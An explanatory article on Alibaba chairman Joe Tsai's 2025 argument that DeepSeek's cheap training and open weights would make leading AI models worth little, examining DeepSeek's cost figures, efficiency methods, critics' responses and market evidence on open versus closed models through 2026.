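# Joe Tsai on DeepSeek, cheap training and whether AI models become a commodity

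## What Tsai said about DeepSeek in 2025

Joe Tsai is the co-founder and chairman of Alibaba Group, a Chinese company that runs the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall and a large cloud computing business, and develops the Qwen AI models. In February 2025, at a conference in Dubai and in a newspaper column, he argued that the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek had shown how to build and run capable AI models far more cheaply than the richest technology companies were doing. He concluded that having the smartest model would eventually be worth very little, and he expected money to move from computing infrastructure to applications. Other people describe this kind of position as the view that AI models are becoming a commodity.

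Tsai, a Yale-educated lawyer born in Taipei, left private equity in 1999 to join Jack Ma's start-up. After some years of withdrawing from the company, he returned as chairman in late 2023. He and the new chief executive, Eddie Wu, then "bet big on AI", according to Fortune's *Joe Tsai*.

Alibaba has a commercial stake in the argument. It gives away many of its Qwen models, and by its own count developers had built more than 90,000 variants of them by February 2025. A business that adopts a free model still needs computers to run it, and Alibaba rents them out. Tsai made the connection himself a year later. According to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), he argued that "full-stack" companies, which own cloud infrastructure, models and applications, have an advantage over firms that only make open models.

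### Training, inference and open weights

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model on which people build many applications. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Developers create both through training, a long computation that adjusts billions of numerical parameters, or weights, until the model performs well. The developer pays for training before anyone uses the model. Inference is running the finished model to answer users, and it costs money with each use. Sellers usually charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one.

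Tsai credited DeepSeek with making both training and inference cheaper. Cheaper training lets more organisations make a model, and cheaper inference lowers the running cost of every application built on it.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Customers can use a closed model only through its maker's service or through licensed partners. Tsai and most of the press call open-weight models "open source".

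### DeepSeek's releases and the market fall

DeepSeek is a laboratory in Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that three computer scientists founded in 2016, according to IBM's *DeepSeek*.

DeepSeek released its model V3 on 26 December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which reduces the computation needed (DeepSeek, 2024). In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company rated V3 as comparable with leading closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and put its training cost at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

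R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The company sold access to R1 for a small fraction of o1's price and published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to modify the model and sell products made with it. Alongside R1 it released six smaller models "distilled" from it, meaning trained on its answers. It rated two of the six as equal to o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model.

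Investors reacted a week later, after DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT over the weekend as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, fell 17%. The fall erased nearly $600 billion of its market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company in American history, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Nvidia also held the previous record, a $279 billion loss in September 2024. Shares in Broadcom, another chipmaker, also fell 17%, and shares in Oracle, a software and cloud company, fell 14%.

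The sellers feared that the technology giants might soon need fewer chips if a small laboratory could match the leaders for under $6 million, using Nvidia chips of reduced capability. Analysts at the investment firm Cantor disagreed the same day. They expected such progress to leave the industry "wanting more compute, not less", and told clients to buy Nvidia. Reporters still compare falls in Nvidia's stock with that day's, as Sen (2026) did in *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock* after a drop of 9.26% in November 2026.

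### The Dubai conversation

Tsai gave his view of DeepSeek on 13 February 2025, seventeen days after the market fall, when he talked for nearly forty minutes with the American film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. The Chinese outlet Blue Whale News (蓝鲸新闻) published a long transcript, *蔡崇信迪拜讲话* (2025). The outlet's editors translated and adjusted the text, so the transcript is a good guide to the order of Tsai's points but not to his exact words.

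Katzenberg asked how DeepSeek compared with rivals such as Grok 3, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and where Alibaba stood among them. Tsai declined to name a leader. Zhang (2025), in *DeepSeek Has Taught Us Value of Open Source*, reported that he described a fairly tight race, in which each new model beats some of the others until somebody launches a better one.

DeepSeek also mattered to Tsai because its engineers had demonstrated "that engineering innovation can drastically lower the cost of training and inference" (Liu, 2025, *DeepSeek Shows Value of Open-Source AI, Alibaba Chairman Says*). He compared training frontier models to raising brilliant children. Perhaps five or six rich families, he said, could pay for a child to earn doctorates in fifteen subjects, from mathematics and physics to biology and psychology. He asked whether the purpose would be to win every Nobel Prize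 or to solve practical problems and produce some economic benefit. After DeepSeek, he predicted, people would "start to shift away from" spending vast sums on computing infrastructure and "start putting resources in applications".

The second lesson Tsai drew was the value of open source. He said the value of developing a closed AI system is "approaching zero". Katzenberg called this a surprising and bold vision, unlike that of the five rich parents. Tsai answered by asking what would happen to everyone else if only five companies could afford the smartest children. He said developers could raise smart children without enormous computing resources if they concentrated on applications and drew on the open-source community, where people share their work and others learn from it.

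Tsai also said, "I think in the future probably smaller models will proliferate" (Teresa, 2025, *Apple partner with Alibaba to offer AI features in China*). In Alibaba's own business, he said, a shopping assistant that recommends goods probably does not need a model with a trillion parameters, just as a shop does not require its staff to have a doctorate in physics to help someone choose clothes. A company could run an open model in its own data centre or even on a laptop, so small firms and individual entrepreneurs could take part. He said it was crazy if five or six companies were spending $60 billion to $80 billion a year on computing infrastructure.

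Tsai also confirmed on stage that Apple had chosen Alibaba as its partner for AI features on iPhones in China, and he gave the phone as an example of a device that needs its own small models. Katzenberg pointed out that Alibaba's shares had risen 8% the day before.

### The column and the Singapore talk

Tsai told Katzenberg that he was writing a column that day for the *South China Morning Post*, the Hong Kong newspaper. Alibaba bought the paper in 2015, and Tsai chairs its board. The column, *Rethinking AI development*, is a better source for his views than any report of the Dubai talk because the wording is his own. He began with the AI summit in Paris, which he had attended that week, and described the existing race as one for "an exclusive club of companies", each investing $60 billion to $80 billion a year. He also mentioned the rich parents and their Nobel laureates again. Malaysia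 SME's *It is no longer about who has the most advanced AI model* reprints the whole text.

In the column, Tsai drew two conclusions from DeepSeek. The first was that the goal of AI development had to change, because cheaper methods of training and operating models show that the "value of making the 'smartest' AI in a vacuum will eventually approach zero". The second was that open-source models "will lead to the democratisation of AI", because smaller companies can build products on them. In the Dubai conversation, however, Tsai deliberately avoided the word "democratise" as overused, according to the transcript by 蓝鲸新闻.

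In the column, Tsai also spelled out a step in his argument that he had left implicit on stage. The "scaling law" is the observed pattern that models become more capable as developers increase the training data, the number of parameters and the computation. Tsai did not deny the pattern, but he argued that economics would limit how far anyone follows it, because "capital will follow commercialised applications that generate revenue". He therefore expected specialised models and agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to multiply. He added that few people can name the person with the highest IQ in the world or care who it is.

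Tsai wrote in the column that capital will go to companies that find cheaper ways of training and deploying AI, as well as to applications. Alibaba's publicists listed this among the highlights in Thailand4's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai on AI Development* (2025). Tsai predicted on stage in Dubai, not in the column, that spending on data centres would fall.

A month later, on 12 March 2025, Tsai emphasised openness rather than cost at a CNBC conference in Singapore. NBC Chicago's *From DeepSeek to job risks* quotes him as saying that the "DeepSeek moment" was "really about the power of open source", not about whether China or the United States had the better AI. He said people could now put a model on their own infrastructure, and the field no longer belonged to the world's five richest companies, which could afford to invest something like $50 billion a year. Alibaba (2025) reported him as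 saying that the market for AI applications would be worth $10 trillion if AI enhanced the work of just 20% of the world's labour force. He also defended Alibaba's new plan to spend at least RMB 380 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

### How strong was the claim about closed models?

Reports of the Dubai talk differ on Tsai's most quoted remark. In both English reports from the Chinese financial news service Yicai, by Liu and by Zhang, he spoke of someone whose "only purpose in life" is to develop a closed system, and the quotation ends there. By that wording, he was dismissing closed models in general, and with them the business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

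The Chinese versions are narrower. In the transcript by 蓝鲸新闻, the worthless aim is to develop a closed system that will be the smartest scholar and win the Nobel Prize. 陳 (Chen), writing for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, worded the qualification differently, as an all-round doctor who harvests Nobel Prizes. Two differently worded translations are unlikely to both contain the qualification unless Tsai said it. The column also supports the narrower version. It uses "in a vacuum" as the qualification instead of the Nobel Prize, omits the word "closed" from the sentence, and says the loss of value will come "eventually". The narrower version is therefore the better reading. Tsai was attacking the pursuit of intelligence for its own sake, and he did not say that every closed model is worthless.

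Read this narrowly, the remark may be a truism, since no company sets out to build a model that nobody will use. Its substance is the further claim that a lead in general intelligence brings a company little extra revenue. OpenAI and its rivals were betting tens of billions of dollars on the opposite.

The reports also differ on the size of the spending. In the Yicai reports, Tsai expected people to stop putting "hundreds of billions of dollars" into infrastructure, and 陳 gave the same order of magnitude in Chinese. The transcript by 蓝鲸新闻 has tens of billions. The larger figure has more support and fits Tsai's own arithmetic: five or six companies spending $60 billion to $80 billion each comes to $300 billion to $480 billion a year.

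### The argument in steps

Put together from the talks and the column, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Engineering makes capable models cheap to train and to run.
2. Open release spreads those models to anyone who wants to use them or build on them.
3. Having the best model is therefore worth little in itself.

Conclusion: money should go to applications, and less of it to the computing infrastructure behind ever more capable models.

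DeepSeek's two releases are the evidence for the first premise, and R1's licence and Alibaba's own Qwen models are the evidence for the second. The third does not follow from those two alone, because a cheap, open model could still be much worse than the best closed one, and customers might pay a great deal for the difference. Tsai answered this briefly in two ways. He said the race was so tight that no lead lasts, and he used the example of a shop assistant to argue that most jobs do not call for a genius. The first answer is about how fast rivals catch up and the second is about what customers need, so either could turn out false while the other held.

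Tsai's case for moving money out of infrastructure also depends on the saving on each model outweighing the growth in use. Every answer an application gives requires inference, so if cheap models lead to a great many applications, total demand for computing could rise even as each answer becomes cheaper. The Cantor analysts expected roughly this in January. On this point Tsai mostly forecast where capital would go rather than giving advice. The claim that money should move rests mainly on his calling the existing level of spending crazy.

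Tsai did not use the word "commodity" in the column, and the reports of his talks in Dubai and Singapore do not quote him using it. Two weeks before the Dubai talk, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist behind the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek’s Big Week* that open-weight models "are commoditizing the foundation-model layer", which he saw as an opportunity for people who build applications. A commodity is a product that buyers treat as interchangeable between sellers, so its price falls towards the cost of supplying it. Tsai's third premise is close to this, but it concerns the value of being ahead rather than how buyers choose between sellers and what they pay.

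## Cheap training: what DeepSeek's figures count

The main evidence for Tsai's first premise, that engineering makes capable models cheap to train, is a calculation in DeepSeek's paper on V3. DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, chips that Nvidia developed for the Chinese market. It counted 2.788 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour) and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, for a total of $5.576 million.

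Nearly all of this went on pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text. V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each trillion took 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips, so pretraining lasted less than two months.

DeepSeek gave no such figure for R1 until later in 2025, when the supplementary material to a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature* put the cost at $294,000. That was in addition to about $6 million for the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) itemises the $294,000, and the table below adds it to the V3 figures.

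| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a preliminary reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The V3 figure leaves out earlier research, including "ablation" experiments, in which engineers retrain a model without some component to find out what that component contributes. DeepSeek did much of that research for its previous model, V2, on which it had already tested V3's two main design ideas. V3 also gained some of its reasoning ability from a model in the R1 series, and the $10,000 for post-training cannot include the cost of making that model. Before training R1, DeepSeek tried its methods on a smaller model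 with 30 billion parameters, using A100s, an older Nvidia chip, but it did not give the cost of those trials.

The $2 rate covers only the use of machines, so researchers' salaries are also missing. V3's cost includes only a couple of months' use of the cluster, though DeepSeek had to acquire the whole cluster to train it.

### How DeepSeek made the saving

The largest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Most layers of V3 instead contain many small networks, the experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, while a shared expert processes every token. This is why V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter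 and each token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed eighteen times as many.

Mixture of experts has two well-known drawbacks. The first is that the router may send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. Engineers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score, which it lowered after any training step in which the expert received too many tokens and raised when the expert received too few. The second drawback is the time spent moving tokens between experts on different machines, which for DeepSeek was about as long as the computation itself. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to four machines and wrote a schedule that sends the data for one piece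 of work while the chips compute another.

DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention memory, which matters more for inference than for training. To produce a new token, a language model consults two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it has computed for every earlier token. Storing them for a long text takes a great deal of memory. V3 stores a much shorter vector *c* for each token, together with a small key that records the token's position. It computes *c* from the token's internal representation *h*, and the full keys *k* and values *v* can be rebuilt from it:

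*c* = *W*₁*h*, *k* = *W*₂*c*, *v* = *W*₃*c*

The model learns the three matrices *W* during training. DeepSeek reported that this performs about as well as ordinary attention.

For most of the heavy arithmetic, DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saves memory and in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can ruin the accuracy of all the numbers scaled with it. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affects only its own group, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit version's.

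Finally, DeepSeek trained V3 to predict later tokens as well as the next one. The model learns more from the same text, although the training run is no shorter. The extra predictions can also speed up inference if the model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them.

These are mostly engineering methods rather than discoveries about intelligence, as Tsai said, and they lower the cost of both training and inference. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) compared the 2.8 million GPU hours DeepSeek reported with standard formulas for training cost, which predict about 2.5 million for a model of this design. The paper concludes that DeepSeek's training followed the known scaling laws. The comparison makes the reported hours plausible, but it doesn't show how many failed or experimental runs came before.

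### Who disputes the number, and who disputes its meaning

Few of DeepSeek's critics reject the sum itself. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the claim "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data. DeepSeek had disclosed most of these omissions alongside the figure, so the complaint applies better to people who presented $5.6 million as the cost of developing the model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions much higher estimates for V3, from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. At $2 an hour, $100 million would pay for 50 million GPU hours, eighteen times what DeepSeek reported. The higher estimates therefore either count much more than the final run or imply that DeepSeek's figures are badly wrong.

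Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the most detailed reply, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, two days after the market fall. He took the $6 million at face value, although he noted that outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the amount of text it was trained on. He objected to comparing that figure with the billions that American companies were spending, because those billions pay for research and for many models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he compared with V3, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, he wrote.

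Amodei used DeepSeek's hardware for a like-for-like comparison with the billions. He cited SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, which had counted 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips at DeepSeek (the generation that includes the H800). Amodei put their cost at around $1 billion and guessed that the major American laboratories had two to three times as many. He warned that the count might be wrong. If it was right, the cluster that trained V3 made up 4% of DeepSeek's chips and would have cost about $40 million to buy at the same average price.

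Amodei also argued that V3 was no cheaper than anyone should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote the essay, so he expected an equally good model to be three to four times cheaper to train by then. He judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, which he thought accounted for another factor of two. A training cost about eight times lower would therefore be "on trend", and he thought DeepSeek had achieved that at best.

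Whether V3 looks exceptional depends on Amodei's guess about the trend. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 1.68 a year. That rate would explain only about a threefold saving, and V3 would look exceptional. Later evidence on language models favours Amodei. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated a factor of about six a year.

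V3 looks much more impressive beside Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts Meta's training at 30.84 million GPU hours, eleven times DeepSeek's, on better chips and for performance that was no better. Meta had released its model only five months earlier, and even if training costs were falling sixfold a year, they would only roughly halve in that time. But Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with eleven times as many active parameters as V3, and that difference in design is enough to explain most of the gap. The comparison shows that DeepSeek was far more efficient than Meta, but it is weaker evidence that DeepSeek was far more efficient than Anthropic or OpenAI.

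Amodei had reasons to play DeepSeek down. He runs a competitor, and he argues in his essay for strict controls on chip exports to China. But his central point helps Tsai's case as much as it hurts it. If V3 was an ordinary point on a falling cost curve, then cheap training does not depend on one gifted team in Hangzhou, and others will reach the same cost. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said he expected several companies to produce models of that quality very cheaply.

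Amodei considered R1 less of an innovation than V3. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces its successful attempts, had only recently become a way of producing reasoning models, and a small amount of spending still produced large gains. He called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could build a good reasoning model on top of a strong base model. He expected it to pass once the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on reinforcement learning. By this account, the $294,000 reflects DeepSeek's timing as well as its skill.

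In testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen also accepted that DeepSeek had made real gains in efficiency, but he rejected the inference that developing and serving highly capable models no longer takes huge numbers of advanced chips.

### Matching a model and leading the field

When Tsai said that engineering can drastically lower the cost of training, he did not distinguish between matching an existing model cheaply and building the world's best model cheaply. DeepSeek's figures are evidence that matching becomes cheap. V3 was comparable with leading closed models that were already on sale, and Amodei put it seven to ten months behind the American models.

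The estimate by Ho and colleagues helps to separate the two claims. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and related each model's capability *C* to the computation *F* used to train it:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family the same way. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. So the computation needed for a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

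Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today and efficiency rises sixfold a year. After two years, training a model with the same capability costs $100 million ÷ 36, or about $2.8 million. A company that spends $100 million again gets 36 times the effective computation, as much as $3.6 billion would have bought with the old methods.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost of the same capability after two years | Effective computation for the same $100 million |
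|---|---|---|
| 1.68 times (Hernandez and Brown) | $35 million | 2.8 times |
| 4 times (Amodei) | $6.3 million | 16 times |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | $2.8 million | 36 times |

The follower in this example spends very little but has not caught up. Better methods raise the effective computation per dollar by the same factor for both companies, so a company that spends 36 times as much still has 36 times the effective computation. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, that advantage is worth 0.168 × log 36, or about 0.6 points, slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Leading becomes cheap only if the leaders keep the savings, and Amodei argued that they spend them all on smarter models.

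A company also could not have kept up with the best models through better methods alone. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, while better methods with a fixed amount of computation would have added about 0.3, or roughly half as much.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain, with estimates across the three Llama families ranging from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. The calculation also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses the evidence that many methods help more as runs get larger. That would favour the biggest spenders. It would also make the follower's cost fall more slowly than in the example, because the methods lose some of their advantage as the required run shrinks.

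### Anthropic's figures for 2026

By the end of 2026, the leading laboratories had themselves shown how much engineering matters. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released measurements of successive Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had been fast enough to dominate the growth in capabilities over the past few years, according to the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

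His colleague Sam McCandlish said on the same day that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that some of these models advanced the frontier. A run of 10²⁶ operations would use about thirty times the computation behind V3 and, at V3's cost per operation, would cost roughly $170 million. Because McCandlish said "most", Anthropic's very largest models may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov observed in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

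This supports Tsai's point about the power of engineering. It also suggests that the final training run of a frontier model can cost a tiny fraction of the $60 billion to $80 billion a year that he thought each of the largest companies was spending. Kaplan thought it possible that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

But Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and reinforcement learning all consume it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that researchers supply ideas and use computing power to test them. He borrows a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45, so doubling the computation available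 to the same researchers speeds up progress by about 37%. The better methods come from experiments, and DeepSeek left the cost of experiments out of its $5.576 million figure. Kaplan's statement therefore gives little support to the idea that leading has become cheap.

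## Whether cheap open models turn AI models into a commodity

Tsai's second premise was that open release lets anyone use or build on capable models. In early 2025, other people went further and argued that AI models in general were becoming a commodity. Kannegieter (2025), in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, argues that frontier models would become commodities, like corn and crude oil, if no company could build and keep a performance lead. In March 2025 he thought this had not happened yet, but that DeepSeek had shown it could.

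A product can be cheap, open or abundant without being a commodity. Even if falling costs make every model cheap, customers may still prefer one and pay extra for it. Models can also remain different as their number grows. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted more than 650 models on sale in December 2025, up from about 250 in January, and found that customers favoured different ones for different work.

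Openness has a more direct effect, because any company with enough computers can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies selling inference in late 2025, up from 27 early in the year, and for some models more than 20 of them competed. The hosts of a given open model all offer the same weights, so hosting it should be close to a commodity business even if the models themselves are not commodities. In practice it is not quite one. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and customers respond only modestly to price. From day-to-day price changes, Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host that cuts its price by 1% gains only slightly more than 1% in use. The gain would be much larger if customers saw the hosts as interchangeable, though perhaps not within a day.

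### The case made in 2025

Ng started from prices. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (the text a model writes) for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. In *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek’s Big Week*, Ng wrote that open weights had helped push prices down and given developers more choice. He thought companies that sell access to their own models would struggle to earn back the cost of training, while application developers could use those models for "mere dollars".

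In a February 2025 essay, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely argued that if Amodei was right that DeepSeek's efficiency was merely on trend, the American laboratories had probably already made similar savings and had been keeping them as profit. They would have to cut their prices to compete with DeepSeek, but their costs would not fall any further. Lovely noted that OpenAI had quickly released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, at roughly double DeepSeek's price. He also thought investors could not sensibly value OpenAI at dozens of times its revenue if it was going to sell a commodity.

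One reader objected in the comments that an open release cuts profits only on models of the same capability and doesn't affect what a company can charge for a better one. Even at the same capability, a lab with more computing power can train a model that is cheaper to run. The reader estimated that three times the training computation would make inference 1.7 times cheaper, which would leave a margin of about 40% at the open model's price.

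Tsai returned to the subject in September 2025 at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of an American podcast. When one host said he wanted the United States to win the AI race, Tsai replied that there was no such thing as winning it, because one model leads one week and another overtakes it the next, according to the transcript of All-In Podcast's *Joe Tsai on US-China Rivalry, AI’s Future, Owning the Nets/Liberty*. He contrasted AI models with Alibaba's online marketplaces, which have network effects because each new seller makes the marketplace more useful to buyers, and vice versa. He was not sure that models have such effects, and said, "I don't think AI is a winner take all field". He defined winning as adopting AI faster.

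These remarks describe a market without a monopolist, which isn't necessarily a commodity market. Carmakers also lack strong network effects, yet they sell different products at very different prices. Tsai was right about the turnover, although it took months rather than weeks. Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used model usually kept its position for only a few months, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest market share at some point in 2025. But when Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it drew customers mainly from its own older Sonnet models and hardly affected the use of other companies' models.

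### How far open models lag behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

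Other measurements give similar or longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. In cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute measured four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, as reported in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model to do well on tests they have seen, so public scores may understate the lag.

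Open models' lag behind closed ones also grows and shrinks in cycles. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a leading laboratory found a new way to make models useful, most recently by having them work as agents. Open models took eight and a half months to match the first closed reasoning model, and about five to six months to match the first good closed agents. The open model Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the researchers' tests, but they still used Claude Fable 5 for their daily work.

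A lag in months is a poor measure of how much worse an open model is at a particular job. Amazon (2026) published results for Ergo and its rivals when it released the model on 1 December, and the gap ranges from zero to very large. The scores below are percentages or points out of 100. The two Amazon tests use tasks from the company's own businesses, and Amazon kept those tasks out of Ergo's training data.

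| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public coding test | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA, public test of professional work | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
| Amazon's software engineering tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, public science test | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
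| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

A buyer could treat the four models as near substitutes for the work in the first two rows, but not for the work in the last two. On the very long tasks, Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8, scored 5.7. The closed models had improved about tenfold on these tasks within one generation, so being a few months behind made a very large difference there, though it made almost none on DeepSWE.

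### What customers chose

In 2025 customers mostly did not choose the cheapest model that did the job, as they would if models were a commodity. The best evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Nagle and Yue (2025) combined its records of use and prices with benchmark scores in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Closed models cost six times as much on average, yet they handled 80% of the tokens and took more than 95% of the revenue. Their advantage on benchmarks was only about 10%, and open models usually caught up within three to six months.

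Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers used a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. Moving all of that use to the better open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Extending this to the whole market, they estimated a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025. The estimate is uncertain because OpenRouter carries just under 1% of the market and its customers may not be typical. Some of the extra spending may also be justified, since, as Nagle and Yue point out, price and benchmark scores leave out other things customers may care about, such as the cost of switching, trust in the supplier or unease about foreign models.

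Demirer and colleagues found a similar result using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud as well as OpenRouter. Open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of equal measured intelligence, but their share of tokens stayed below 30%. More than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their work to one. Programmers chose models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play mostly used much weaker ones. That supports Tsai's remark that a shopping assistant does not need a doctorate in physics, but it also shows that some customers do want highly capable models.

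*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. But the study compares different models, and the more expensive ones tend to be better, so it does not measure how many customers a company would gain by only cutting a model's price.

Customers shifted towards open models in 2026. By June, open models accounted for 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, could classify as open or closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter in August were open, seven of them Chinese. The shift extended beyond OpenRouter. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the hosting company Fireworks alone was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume OpenAI's service for developers handled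 at the end of March.

Open models account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter, but probably not most of the spending. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, as they did in 2025, their 31% share of the tokens would bring in nearly three quarters of the money.

Large American companies have adopted open models too. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' Republican chairmen see the use of Chinese models as a danger to national security, but they agree with Tsai that it is spreading because the models are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American ones. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding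 and taking inventory.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. Neither company had paid the developers anything. Both pay only for computing, so for them the price of the model itself has fallen to zero.

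But a free model is not always easy to replace. DoorDash estimated that removing one Chinese model from a larger system could take six months. Mozilla found a related problem when it surveyed developers. More of them used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), but open models reached production less often, by 12 percentage points. Mozilla, a champion of open source, blames poor deployment tools rather than the models' abilities.

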